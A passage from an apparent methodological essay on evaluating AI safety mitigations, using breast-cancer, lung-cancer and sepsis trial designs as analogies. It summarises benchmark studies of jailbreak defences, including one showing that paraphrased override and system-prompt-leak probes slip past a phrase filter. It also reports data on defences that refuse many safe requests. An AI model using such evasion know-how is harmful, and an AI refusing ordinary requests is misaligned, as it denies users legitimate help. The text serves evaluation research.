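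The gap narrowed as models improved, and the two methods were about equal at 7 billion parameters. Current frontier models may well make better use of feedback, and safety failures differ from programming errors, so the result is mainly a reason to include plain retrying as a control.

The results of *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) are compatible with Verma's, although they seem to conflict. Its minimal retry baseline brought only small and inconsistent gains for small models, but the prompt in that baseline included a notice that the previous answer was wrong, whereas Verma's fresh attempts included no information about the failure. Verma also tested a similar notice, along with the failed program, and it did worse than a fresh attempt in the smaller models.

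The cleanest test of a repair step is to randomly assign every request that failed inspection to either the repair or a fresh attempt with the original prompt. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, written about trials of pain treatments, also recommends measuring patients several times before treatment. A developer can likewise run each request several times before putting it in the "failing" group.

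Retrying also helps attackers. A harmful request that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a developer should not count a request as safe after one harmless response.

### Judges whose errors depend on the mitigation

All of these calculations depend on labelling answers as bad or acceptable, which is usually done by another language model. Suppose this judge correctly labels 90% of bad answers and 90% of acceptable ones under both prompts. A true failure rate of q then appears as 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Every difference between prompts shrinks by a fifth, so −30 becomes −24 and +20 becomes +16. The signs stay the same, and so does the break-even bar, because g and l shrink by the same factor. Ratios between rates do change. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical trial in which 80%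 of patients respond to one treatment and 40% to the other. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, these rates would appear as 74% and 42%, and their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.76.

The damage is worse when the judge's errors differ between mitigations. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact bias. Let α be the share of acceptable answers that the judge marks as bad, β the share of bad answers that it marks as acceptable, and q the true failure rate. The judge's net error in one arm is

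b = α(1 − q) − βq

and the error in the measured difference is b in one arm minus b in the other. In the running example, suppose the judge overlooks half of the needless refusals under the strict prompt because they are polite and contain some general information, but makes no other mistakes. Ordinary requests then appear to fail 15% of the time under the strict prompt instead of 30%, and its measured harm to them falls from 20 points to 5. Its overall failure rate appears to be 13.5%. The developer would choose it over the careful prompt, at 19%, although its true rate is 24%.

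Crayton found errors like these in a study of how six models respond to questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. This spread could be partly due to chance, since each prompt had only 48 answers. In a larger comparison of 300 matched pairs of models and questions, a follow-up message expressing confidence that the model knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral message, based on the automatic scorer's labels. When a second language model rated the same answers, the increase was 2.3 points and might have been zero. Two other comparisons went in the same direction with both raters. The second rater was not human either, so these figures measure disagreement between two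 automated raters.

Analysts can try to correct such errors with separate error rates for each treatment. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) does this with a model that assumes the rates don't otherwise vary with a person's characteristics. That assumption is doubtful for requests, since a judge may find needless refusals harder to recognise than harmful help. The correction can also be too imprecise to use. When Crayton applied such a correction to a different contrast, the corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. It seems better to have careful raters label a sample of the same requests under both mitigations and compare those labels directly.

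Another problem arises when one judge reads the whole exchange and decides both the request's type and whether the answer failed. A mistake about one then tends to come with a mistake about the other. Suppose each prompt is tested on 300 harmful and 700 ordinary requests. Under the careful prompt, the judge misreads 70 detailed but harmless answers as harmful help, and therefore labels those ordinary requests as harmful. It makes no such mistake under the strict prompt, which produces fewer detailed answers. Among requests labelled harmful, the careful prompt appears to fail on 190 of 370 (51%) and the strict prompt on 30 of 300 (10%). The strict prompt's apparent benefit on these requests grows from 30 percentage points to 41, and the interaction grows from 50 points to 60. Random labelling errors would make the interaction look smaller, but these linked errors make it look larger and could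 create one where none exists.

The developer can prevent this by fixing the type labels before generating any answers, or by giving the labelling judge only the request. A different judge should then rate the answers without seeing the type labels or the name of the mitigation. Farahat recommends similar blinding for human readers. In the LinkedIn audit, "remote" labels given by a reader who could see salaries followed pay about three times as steeply as labels given with salaries hidden, although the difference was not conclusive.

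## Medical trials with imperfect tests, and trials of rules

Breast cancer researchers ran into many of these labelling problems while studying HER2, a receptor on the surface of cells. Roughly 15% to 20% of breast cancers have far too much of it, usually because the tumour has extra copies of the gene. Two trials, B-31 and N9831, tested adding trastuzumab, an antibody that attaches to HER2, to chemotherapy after surgery in women with HER2-positive tumours. After ten years, 73.7% of the women who received trastuzumab were alive and free of disease, compared with 62.2% of those who received chemotherapy alone, according to Fehrenbacher, Cecchini and colleagues in *NSABP B-47/NRG Oncology Phase III Randomized Trial Comparing Adjuvant Chemotherapy*.

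Pathologists use two tests to decide whether a tumour is HER2-positive. One stains the protein, and they score the stain by eye from 0 to 3+. The other, FISH, counts copies of the gene relative to a reference point on the same chromosome. In B-31, a tumour was positive if it scored 3+ or had a FISH ratio of at least 2. These cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. American guidelines tightened both in 2007, requiring strong staining in more than 30% of tumour cells instead of 10%, and a ratio above 2.2 (Mukohara, 2011, *Role of HER2-Targeted Agents in Adjuvant Treatment for Breast Cancer*).

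### A benefit in women who should not have had one

B-31 relied on each hospital's own laboratory for the HER2 result. When a central laboratory later retested stored samples from 1,787 women, 174 (9.7%) met neither criterion. Trastuzumab should have done little for these women, but it seemed to cut their risk of recurrence or death by two thirds (relative risk 0.34, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.80). There was no significant evidence that they benefited less than the others (interaction p = 0.47). In MDedge's *Trastuzumab May Aid in Some HER2-Negative Breast Cancers*, the B-31 researcher Soonmyung Paik said, "We couldn't find any subset that didn't benefit from trastuzumab," but acknowledged that the subsets were small.

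N9831 had 103 such women, and their hazard ratio was 0.51, although this could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). Perez, Baehner and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between quantitative human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 gene expression*, measured how active the HER2 gene was in 901 tumours from N9831. The data did not support their prediction that the benefit would grow with the gene's activity. The hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 0.31 for tumours that were negative on this test and 0.55 for those that were positive.

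Pogue-Geile, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting degree of benefit from adjuvant trastuzumab in NSABP trial B-31*, built a model from eight genes to predict how much each woman would benefit. They split the sample as advised, building the model on 588 women and testing it on 991 others. The model separated the 991 into three groups with hazard ratios of 1.58, 0.60 and 0.28, and the interaction was highly significant. HER2-negative tumours fell into the middle group, which seemed to justify giving these patients trastuzumab. But both sets of women came from B-31, so a local laboratory had classified all of these tumours as positive.

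The B-47 trial tested the idea directly by randomising 3,270 women with "HER2-low" tumours to chemotherapy with or without a year of trastuzumab. Tumours counted as HER2-low if they had a staining score of 1+ or 2+ and no extra copies of the HER2 gene.

| Trial | Women in the comparison | Local result | Central result | Hazard ratio with trastuzumab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-31 | 174 | Positive | Negative | 0.34 |
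| N9831 | 103 | Positive | Negative | 0.51 |
| B-47 | 3,270 | Low | Not required | 0.98 |

After five years, 89.8% of the women on trastuzumab and 89.2% of the others were alive without invasive disease. The interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.25, which excludes the ratio of 0.60 for the gene model's middle group. Serious heart problems were more common on trastuzumab (2.3% against 0.4%), so treating these women would have harmed some of them with no apparent benefit.

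In B-47, 30 women who scored 2+ died on trastuzumab and 15 died without it, while deaths were about equal among women who scored 1+ (interaction p = 0.03). Fehrenbacher and colleagues had no biological explanation for this difference. They tested four characteristics against both survival and recurrence. Even if none of these characteristics changed trastuzumab's effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about one time in five.

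### Why the trials disagree

Chance is the obvious explanation, since 174 women is a small group and the researchers had looked at several subgroups. The relative risk of death also suggests chance. It was 0.08, a 92% reduction, and no one would expect a drug to work that much better in patients who lack its target. But N9831 also showed an apparent benefit, so chance would have to explain both results. A rough pooling of the two groups, with more weight for the more precise estimate, gives a hazard ratio of 0.41 and a p-value of about 0.006. That pooled estimate is about 2.5 standard errors from the B-47 result. Chance could still be the whole explanation.

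The central laboratory might instead have missed some HER2-positive tumours. Such misses would be concentrated among these 174 women, because a local laboratory had already called all of their tumours positive. Suppose 92% of the 1,787 tumours were truly positive, and the central laboratory missed 3% of those and made no other mistakes. It would then call 192 tumours negative, of which 49, about a quarter, would truly be positive. Among women whose local result was negative, hardly any tumours with a negative central result would truly be positive.

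But this effect is too small to explain the result. If trastuzumab halves the risk for truly positive women and does nothing for the rest, a group with a quarter true positives would have a hazard ratio of about 0.87. Even a ratio of 0.80, the least favourable end of the B-31 interval, would require 40% true positives. Fehrenbacher and colleagues also give direct evidence that the central test results were right. The disputed tumours had the same HER2 gene activity as ordinary negative ones, and three pathologists who reviewed them agreed that 95% were negative.

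Fehrenbacher and colleagues also doubt that the two laboratories disagreed because they tested different pieces of an uneven tumour. The share of positive results that the central laboratory rejected fell from 18% to 6% once the trial accepted results only from qualified laboratories, and using better laboratories would not have changed which pieces of tumour the hospitals sent.

It is also possible that both findings are roughly right, because they concern different women. Every woman in the B-31 subgroup had one positive and one negative test, while the women in B-47 had no positive test. The claim by Fehrenbacher and colleagues that B-47 "refutes" the earlier subgroup findings therefore seems slightly too strong. B-47 shows that a doctor should not give trastuzumab to a woman whose tests are all low. It is only indirect evidence about a woman who tests positive at a first laboratory and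 negative at a second, and Fehrenbacher and colleagues concede that it doesn't clearly explain the earlier benefit. Chance still seems the most likely main cause of that benefit, perhaps along with a few missed positives.

Developers can create the same kind of group without noticing. If a second classifier reviews every request the first one flags, the requests it clears form a group on which the two classifiers disagree. These requests end up labeled "ordinary", like those the first classifier never flagged, but an experiment on the never-flagged requests is weak evidence about the cleared ones.

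### The same label with a different drug

HER2-low turned out to be a useful label for a different drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, which attaches about eight chemotherapy molecules to each trastuzumab antibody. *Metastatic Triple Negative Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that this drug works at HER2 levels too low for the older treatments, partly because the chemotherapy can leak out of the cells it enters and kill their neighbours. The drug needs only enough HER2 to deliver the chemotherapy. Zhang and Peng (2022), in *Current Biological, Pathological and Clinical Landscape of HER2-Low Breast Cancer*, put the number of receptors per cell at about 20,000 for a score of 0, 100,000 for 1+ and 2.3 million for 3+.

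The DESTINY-Breast04 trial randomised 557 patients with HER2-low cancer that had spread, giving two thirds of them the new drug and the rest ordinary chemotherapy. Median survival was 23.4 months on the drug and 16.8 months on chemotherapy (a hazard ratio of 0.64). *A Systematic Review of Major Advances in Breast Cancer Therapeutics in 2025* reports that the benefit lasted in a longer follow-up, with median survival of 22.9 against 16.8 months. These patients had more advanced disease than the women in B-47, so the drug is not the only difference between the trials. Still, a marker that doesn't help in choosing one treatment can help in choosing another. Similarly, a topic label that doesn't help a developer choose between two system prompts may help in deciding when to switch models.

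*HER2-Low and HER2-Ultralow Metastatic Breast Cancer and Trastuzumab Deruxtecan* credits these results with establishing HER2-low as a clinically relevant subtype. The subtype is relevant in that it now determines who can get the drug. But DESTINY-Breast04 enrolled only HER2-low patients, so it could not show that they benefit more than patients with even less HER2. Antoniou and colleagues warn against this kind of enrichment trial when researchers don't yet know whether marker-negative patients would benefit.

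Some evidence already suggests that the boundary is in the wrong place. Zhang and Peng cite early results from a small trial in which 33.3% of HER2-low patients and 30.6% of those with a score of 0 responded to the drug. *Antibody–drug conjugates beyond HER2* reports that a later trial, DESTINY-Breast06, lowered the HER2 threshold for entry and included 153 "HER2-ultralow" patients among its 866.

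The label is also unstable. Zhang and Peng describe two studies that compared the original tumour with a later one from the same patient. The HER2-low result differed between the two tumours in 38% of cases in one study and 66% in the other. Pathologists also often disagree about low scores, because the staining test was originally designed to detect very high levels. If the drug works about equally well on both sides of the boundary, these errors would change who gets it without improving the choice.

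### Adding errors to a stroke trial

*Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry offered no advantage* adds known amounts of error to data from a real trial, which avoids the problem of not knowing exactly which HER2 results were wrong. The trial, ENOS, tested the blood pressure drug GTN in 4,011 stroke patients at 173 hospitals. Local doctors diagnosed the type of stroke, and experts who did not know which treatment each patient had received then reviewed the brain scans. The local and final diagnoses agreed for 98% of patients, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance).

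GTN had no clear effect in either type of stroke, so the researchers added one to the data. Among patients on GTN, they improved the score on the standard 0-to-6 disability scale by one point for 10% of those with a clot and worsened it by one point for 30% of those with bleeding. Then they changed diagnoses at random, at 3 to 20 times the real error rate. As the previous section described, the estimated harm shrank much faster than the estimated benefit. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means more disability on GTN, and the share of wrong diagnoses is approximate.

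| Wrong diagnoses | Kappa | Odds ratio, clot | Odds ratio, bleeding | Median p-value for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.87 | 1.34 | 0.009 |
| 7% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| 12% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 23% | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| 35% | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 46% | 0.21 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

The effect averaged over all patients stayed almost the same, even in a re-analysis with the highest error rate, because diagnostic errors changed which group a patient was in but not the treatment or the outcome. A good overall result is therefore no evidence that the labels are accurate. Even with no diagnostic errors and about 4,000 patients, more than a quarter of the simulated trials failed to detect the interaction at the 5% level.

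The classifier in the running example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, has a kappa of 0.56. This falls between the third and fourth rows, where a typical trial goes from just significant to clearly non-significant. At the real error rate, however, using the expert diagnoses instead of the local ones made no difference, and the expert review cost money and took time. Careful relabelling is most useful when the existing labels are poor and there is good reason to expect an interaction. The simulated errors were random, so the study can't show how harmful errors are when they are related to the effect.

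### IPASS and the measured mutation

Sometimes a better label completely changes the answer. Gefitinib is a pill that blocks EGFR, another receptor that can drive cancer. Early studies suggested it worked best in women, people who had never smoked, East Asian patients and people with adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The IPASS trial, which Mok and colleagues reported in 2009, therefore enrolled 1,217 patients in East Asia with adenocarcinoma who had smoked little or not at all, and randomised them to gefitinib or chemotherapy.

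Overall, gefitinib looked better than chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 0.74 for the cancer getting worse or the patient dying. But the curves for the two treatments crossed, because chemotherapy did better for about six months and gefitinib did better afterwards. Crossing curves often mean that a group contains two kinds of patient. The investigators could test 437 tumours for mutations in the EGFR gene, and about 60% had one.

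| | Hazard ratio, gefitinib against chemotherapy | Tumour shrank on gefitinib | Tumour shrank on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation (261 patients) | 0.48 | 71% | 47% |
| No mutation (176 patients) | 2.85 | 1% | 24% |

Smoking history and the other traits served as a predicted label for the mutation, with a positive predictive value of about 60%. A doctor who relied on them would have given gefitinib to everyone in the trial, although it was a much worse choice for about 40% of the patients. Measuring the mutation revealed that the treatment effect reversed between patients with and without it. The two hazard ratios differ by about eight standard errors on the log scale, so a search through many subgroups is very unlikely to have produced the reversal by chance. Researchers also had a biological reason to expect it.

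Only about a third of the patients had a usable mutation result, and they may not have been typical. Overall survival was similar in the two arms, probably because many patients received the other treatment once their cancer progressed. So IPASS is strong evidence about which drug to give first, but it doesn't show that a wrong first choice shortened lives.

For a developer, the closest parallel is using a label like "medical topic" as a proxy for "disguised request for a poison". A mitigation with a modest average effect across the topic may greatly improve responses to one kind of request and worsen responses to another. More runs with the same topic label would estimate that average more precisely but wouldn't reveal the two kinds.

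### Randomising the rule itself

IPASS randomised patients between treatments, and the rule came from analysing the results. Researchers can also randomise whether the rule is used, by assigning each patient at random either to the treatment that a test recommends or to treatment given without regard to the test. This is called a biomarker-strategy design. Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018), in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design*, explain why its results can be weak or misleading, even though it seems to be the most direct test of a rule and some researchers regard it as the gold standard.

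In the most common version, everyone in the comparison arm gets the standard treatment. In the other arm, patients get the new treatment if they test positive and the standard one if they test negative. Many patients would therefore get the same treatment in either arm, and they add only noise to the comparison. The trial also can't show whether the new treatment would have helped patients who test negative, because none of them receive it.

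Suppose the developer in the running example compares routing with "always careful". The classifier flags 38% of requests, so the other 62% get the careful prompt in both arms. Routing fails on 14.6% of requests and "always careful" on 19%, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 2,300 requests. The developer could answer the same question by classifying every request first and randomising only the flagged ones. The difference to detect is then 11.6 percentage points, which takes about 415 flagged requests, or about 1,100 requests before flagging.

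A worse problem is that a useless test can appear to work. Suppose the new treatment raises every patient's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the test selects a random 38% of patients to receive it. The arm with the test then does 3.8 points better than an arm in which everyone gets the standard treatment. The researchers might recommend the test, although giving everyone the new treatment would gain 10 points.

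Kunz and colleagues show how to prevent this. In a version of the design that randomises treatment within the comparison arm, the researchers should give the new treatment to the same share of patients as the test does. If p is the share of patients who truly have the marker, the expected difference between the arms is then

p(1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × interaction

This is zero if the test is no better than guessing or if the treatment effect doesn't depend on the marker. Researchers often don't know beforehand what share of patients will test positive, so Kunz and colleagues also offer an analysis that separates the interaction from the overall treatment effect whatever that share is.

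In the running example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 50, or 6.3 points in favour of routing. But beating a random mixture of treatments shows that the labels contain useful information, not that a developer should use them. The table gives the failure rate of each possible arm at two shares of harmful requests.

| Arm | 30% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier chooses the prompt | 14.6% | 14.1% |
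| Random choice, strict prompt equally often | 20.9% | 15.5% |
| Always careful | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Always strict | 24.0% | 29.0% |

As the previous section showed, routing does worse than the careful prompt when 5% of requests are harmful, but it still does better than the random mixture and much better than the strict prompt. A company that had always used the strict prompt could therefore run a well-run trial of a new router against it, cut failures by half, and adopt the router even though the careful prompt would have done better.

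Randomising the rule makes more sense when the sorting affects people. A biopsy can cause complications, and waiting for the result can delay treatment. Similarly, a classifier can slow every reply, and users may change how they write once they notice that some topics get a different model. A trial that only compares mitigations within each label would miss these effects.

### SHIVA

The French SHIVA trial, which Le Tourneau and colleagues reported in 2015, tested a rule for many types of cancer, under which doctors choose a drug by the tumour's molecular changes instead of by the organ where the cancer began. The researchers analysed tumours from 741 patients whose standard treatments had failed, and 293 of these patients had a change that matched one of the available drugs. They randomised 195 of the 293 to either the matched drug or their doctor's choice of treatment, usually chemotherapy.

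Everyone in SHIVA's comparison had a match, so the two arms were not filled with patients on the same treatment. The rule still did not help, as the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.3 months with matching and 2.0 months without it (hazard ratio 0.88, interval 0.65 to 1.19). Severe side effects were somewhat more common on the matched drugs.

Matching drugs to molecular changes has worked for trastuzumab and gefitinib, so SHIVA's result does not rule out the approach. SHIVA's rule matched about ten drug regimens to changes in three groups of cell signals, and many of the matches had worked only in other cancers. Averaging the results could easily hide one good match among several bad ones. The overall result also does not show what went wrong. The tests may have been inaccurate, the changes may not have been driving those tumours, or the drugs may have been too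 weak.

A router with ten categories and ten mitigations has the same weakness. If it does no better than a fixed choice, the developer still has to evaluate each pairing separately, and a trial large enough to evaluate the whole router will usually be too small for that.

### Inferred classes in sepsis and lung failure

Laboratories can measure HER2 and EGFR, but researchers in intensive care now choose treatments by patient classes that are more like the types a language model router infers. In sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, some patients seem to have an overactive immune system and others an exhausted one. A drug that calms the immune system might therefore help the first group and endanger the second.

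The ImmunoSep trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2025, used two blood markers to sort patients. Those with very high ferritin, a sign of runaway inflammation, received anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal. Those with few HLA-DR molecules on certain white blood cells, a sign of immune exhaustion, received interferon gamma, which stimulates the immune system. A control group, sorted the same way, received placebo. Organ function improved by the amount set in advance within nine days in 35.1% of 131 treated patients and 17.9% of 145 on placebo. Deaths over 28 days did not clearly differ between the groups.

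This result is encouraging, and much better than SHIVA's. But every treated patient got the drug that the rule recommended, so the trial compared the rule only with giving neither drug, not with giving everyone anakinra or everyone interferon. Large trials in the 1990s had failed to show that anakinra saved lives among sepsis patients in general, which is indirect evidence that sorting matters. A direct test would have to give some patients the drug meant for the other class, and doctors may reasonably think that too dangerous. Developers seldom have this reason to skip the direct test, because they can test the "wrong" mitigation offline without harming anyone.

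Researchers have been inferring patient classes for longer in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. They applied latent class analysis, a clustering method, to data from earlier trials and repeatedly found a more inflamed class and a less inflamed one. In a 2017 re-analysis of a trial with 1,000 patients, mortality was 18% with generous fluids and 26% with restricted fluids in the less inflamed class, compared with 50% and 40% in the more inflamed class. The interaction had a p-value of 0.004, the same as in PRAISE, whose subgroup effect did not appear in the next trial.

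Results for statins were less consistent. One re-analysis found better survival on simvastatin in the more inflamed class, but another found no such pattern for rosuvastatin, a closely related drug. The two drugs may have different effects, or the first result may have been due to chance. Re-analysing more old trials is unlikely to show which.

PANTHER, a newer trial in patients with acute respiratory failure, uses the more informative design. It assigns each patient to one of two classes soon after admission, then randomises patients within each class to usual care, simvastatin or baricitinib, another anti-inflammatory drug. This allows a fair comparison of the treatments in each class, so the researchers can estimate the value of any rule that chooses treatment by class, and of giving everyone the same drug. The original classes came from a long list of measurements, but doctors at the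 bedside need to classify patients from a few quick ones. PANTHER randomises within the class assigned at the bedside, so it measures effects in the groups that doctors would be able to identify and treat.

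## Benchmark experiments on whether mitigations work differently by input

Language model researchers can make the same kind of comparison as PANTHER without recruiting anyone, by running a fixed set of requests with and without a mitigation and breaking down the results by request type. A developer can use such a study to judge whether the effects differ enough between types to make routing worthwhile. Published studies contain some enormous differences, but most report each group separately without testing the interaction between mitigation and type. They also have to account for the fact that a model's answers change even without a mitigation.

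### How much answers change without a mitigation

Suppose a request fails 20% of the time under the careful prompt, and the strict prompt doesn't change that rate. If a developer runs the request once under each prompt, the two outcomes will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. In half of those cases the strict prompt will seem to have fixed a failure, which is regression to the mean again. Two runs of the careful prompt would differ just as often, so the simplest control is to rerun the careful prompt.

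Paraphrasing an input shows how much a model reacts to a change of wording, which a rerun can't show. *Compared to What?* reports that on 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. The researchers also re-examined a published study that had found models' treatment decisions to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Compared with paraphrases, only 5 of 120 effects were significant, and about six would be expected by chance. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so comparing with paraphrases doesn't hide all bias.

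Larger edits probably change more answers, so the researchers made each paraphrase alter nearly the same share of the text as the edit they were testing. They also recommend comparing answer probabilities where possible. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model's behaviour has changed, even though "yes" is still its most likely answer.

The equivalent control for a safety prompt is an inert rewording of the original prompt that changes a similar amount of text. A developer needs this control for every type of request, because Larsen's results showed that some types are less stable than others. Suppose a new prompt changes 30% of verdicts on copyright requests and 10% on self-harm requests, while an inert rewording changes 28% and 9%. The apparent interaction is 20 points, but subtracting the control's changes reduces it to (30 − 28) − (10 − 9) = 1 point.

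This correction matters most when researchers count changed answers. Random changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average failure rate, so researchers don't need a rerun to remove bias from that average, although a rerun shows how large a difference chance can produce. An inert rewording is still useful because a particular wording can also shift the average.

### Safe and unsafe requests

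The clearest reversals are between unsafe and safe requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six small open-weight models. Many of the requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe requests and safe ones that look alarming. The table shows the results for two of the defences. PriorityGoal adds safety instructions to the prompt, and Self-Defend makes the model examine the request before answering.

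| Model | Unsafe answered, no defence | Unsafe answered, PriorityGoal | Unsafe answered, Self-Defend | Safe refused, no defence | Safe refused, Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 25.6% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 80.8% |
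| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 18.6% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 52.4% |

Self-Defend improved results on unsafe requests and worsened them on safe ones in all six models. On Mistral, results were 27 points better on unsafe requests and 80 points worse on safe ones. Zhang and colleagues report the two groups separately. With about 200 requests in each, chance can't explain reversals of this size.

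The variation is therefore large enough to justify choosing a mitigation by group, if a system could tell the two groups apart. That condition is demanding, because Self-Defend is itself an attempt to do this. A classifier that did it reliably could refuse the unsafe requests, and the choice of mitigation would hardly matter.

PriorityGoal's effect depended on the model. It cut unsafe answers by 11 to 24 points on three models but raised them by 18 points on Llama, an increase about five standard errors from zero. A developer who chose it for Llama after testing it on Phi would have made Llama less safe.

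Measured refusal rates also depend on which safe requests are tested. PPL, another of the defences, rejects text that a language model finds statistically improbable. With PPL, models fully refused 12% to 20% of XSTest's safe requests, depending on the model, but 43% to 45% of ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations. Without it, they refused 2% to 3% of those ordinary requests. PPL also reduced unsafe answers by at most 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues still say that rule-based filters like PPL are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because PPL needed little compute and hardly affected accuracy on exam questions. Their own refusal figures seem a strong argument against that recommendation.

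### Subjects and threats

A mitigation's side effects can also differ by subject area. Zhang and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks answers before release, on multiple-choice exam questions. On Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed at 48% in maths but fell from 53% to 15% in health and from 31% to 9% in law. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. With about 900 health questions and 1,300 in each of the other subjects, these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

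A developer still can't decide from these results where to use LlamaGuard, because that requires knowing the benefit and the side effects for the same group of requests. Zhang and colleagues did not break down unsafe answers by subject, so the benefit in health conversations is unknown. LlamaGuard did not reduce accuracy on maths questions, but these rarely contain much harm to prevent.

A mitigation's computing demands can justify sorting inputs even without a reversal. SmoothLLM, which processes several altered copies of each request, raised latency and energy use on Llama 3.1 by more than 400%. As with Cuzick's example of chemotherapy, it may make sense to reserve such a mitigation for the inputs that benefit most.

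In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to match defences to types of attack. The main targets were small programs that imitate a chat service without using a language model. One had no defences, one had a filter for suspicious phrases, and one had usage limits, including one on the rate of requests. The fourth had the filter and the usage limits, as well as access controls for tools and a scrubber for private data. Maiorano sent each target 17 probes and counted the weaknesses they exposed.

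| Threat | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding safety rules | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosing sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaking the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consuming excessive resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Maiorano concludes that the filter closes the first and fourth threats, while usage limits close the second and fifth. But the third column of results shows zeros for all four threats. The speed limit cut off later probes regardless of their content, so an attacker who waited between requests would have avoided it. Maiorano acknowledges this side effect, and that adding defences one at a time can't show how they interact. Measuring interactions would require testing every combination, or 2ᵏ targets for k defences.

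The phrase filter blocked a smaller share of attempts when they were paraphrased. On a larger set of 60 probes with five paraphrases each, it blocked 4 of 20 original attempts to override safety rules but only 5 of 100 paraphrased ones. For system prompt leaks, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 paraphrases. The reported p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 overstate the evidence because they treat paraphrases of the same probe as independent. More seriously, the filter missed 80% of the original override attempts in this set, although it had stopped every override attempt in the smaller one.

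Once Maiorano slowed the requests down, usage limits blocked none of them, original or paraphrased, so paraphrasing could not lower the blocking rate. Putting a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences gave the same blocking rates as the phrase filter alone. Maiorano infers that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. However, the test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a fixed phrase or an error code, so it could have missed refusals in the model's own words.

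### Languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a safety instruction reduced harm in English and increased it in Japanese. The abstract describes four preregistered studies with 1,584 simulations, but according to the methods section, the first study, which produced the Japanese result, was exploratory.

In each simulation, ten copies of a model play people in a closed residential facility, where events become more coercive over 15 turns. Some or all of the copies receive an English instruction to refuse harmful activities and protect others. The outcome is an index, based mainly on keywords, that adds standardised scores for private thoughts and sexual content and subtracts a standardised score for protective statements. A higher index is meant to be worse.

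The first study ran Llama 3.3 70B 150 times. When all ten characters had the instruction instead of none, the average score fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui tested each language separately, but the published averages and standard deviations imply an interaction of 4.0 points with a standard error of about 0.85, so the instruction very probably worked differently in the two languages. Most of this difference comes from the large improvement in English. The evidence that the instruction made things worse in Japanese is weak, because the p-value is 0.038 and the study confirmed none of its four original hypotheses.

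The second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs and did include a preregistered interaction test. Fukui first ran every language with either all or none of the characters instructed, then split the languages into eight where the score had risen and eight where it had fallen. The second stage added runs with intermediate numbers of instructed characters. The interaction between instruction and group was significant (p = 0.0003), but the test seems to include the first-stage runs used to define the groups. Sorting languages by the sign of their results makes the groups look different even if language has no effect. Across the eight languages with rising scores, the estimated harm was small and not significant.

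Language probably does matter for this model, though. The 16 estimated effects have a standard deviation of about 1.2, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.6 if runs vary as much as in the first study.

The rising scores may not represent harm. The two groups of languages differed significantly only in how often characters wrote private thoughts, such as asides in brackets. Their changes in sexual content and protective statements were similar. A developer might not count private thoughts as failures, and without them there would be no clear interaction. Fukui also reports that "dissociation" increased in 15 of 16 languages, but that index goes up with protective statements and down with sexual content, so it can rise when the instruction is working as intended.

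A third study, of 180 runs, tested whether telling characters to address individuals by name would repair the Japanese result. The score should have fallen but rose from −0.12 to 0.43, although the difference could be chance.

The fourth study repeated the comparison on two other models, with ten runs per condition. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where a negative number is an improvement.

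| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (first study) | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

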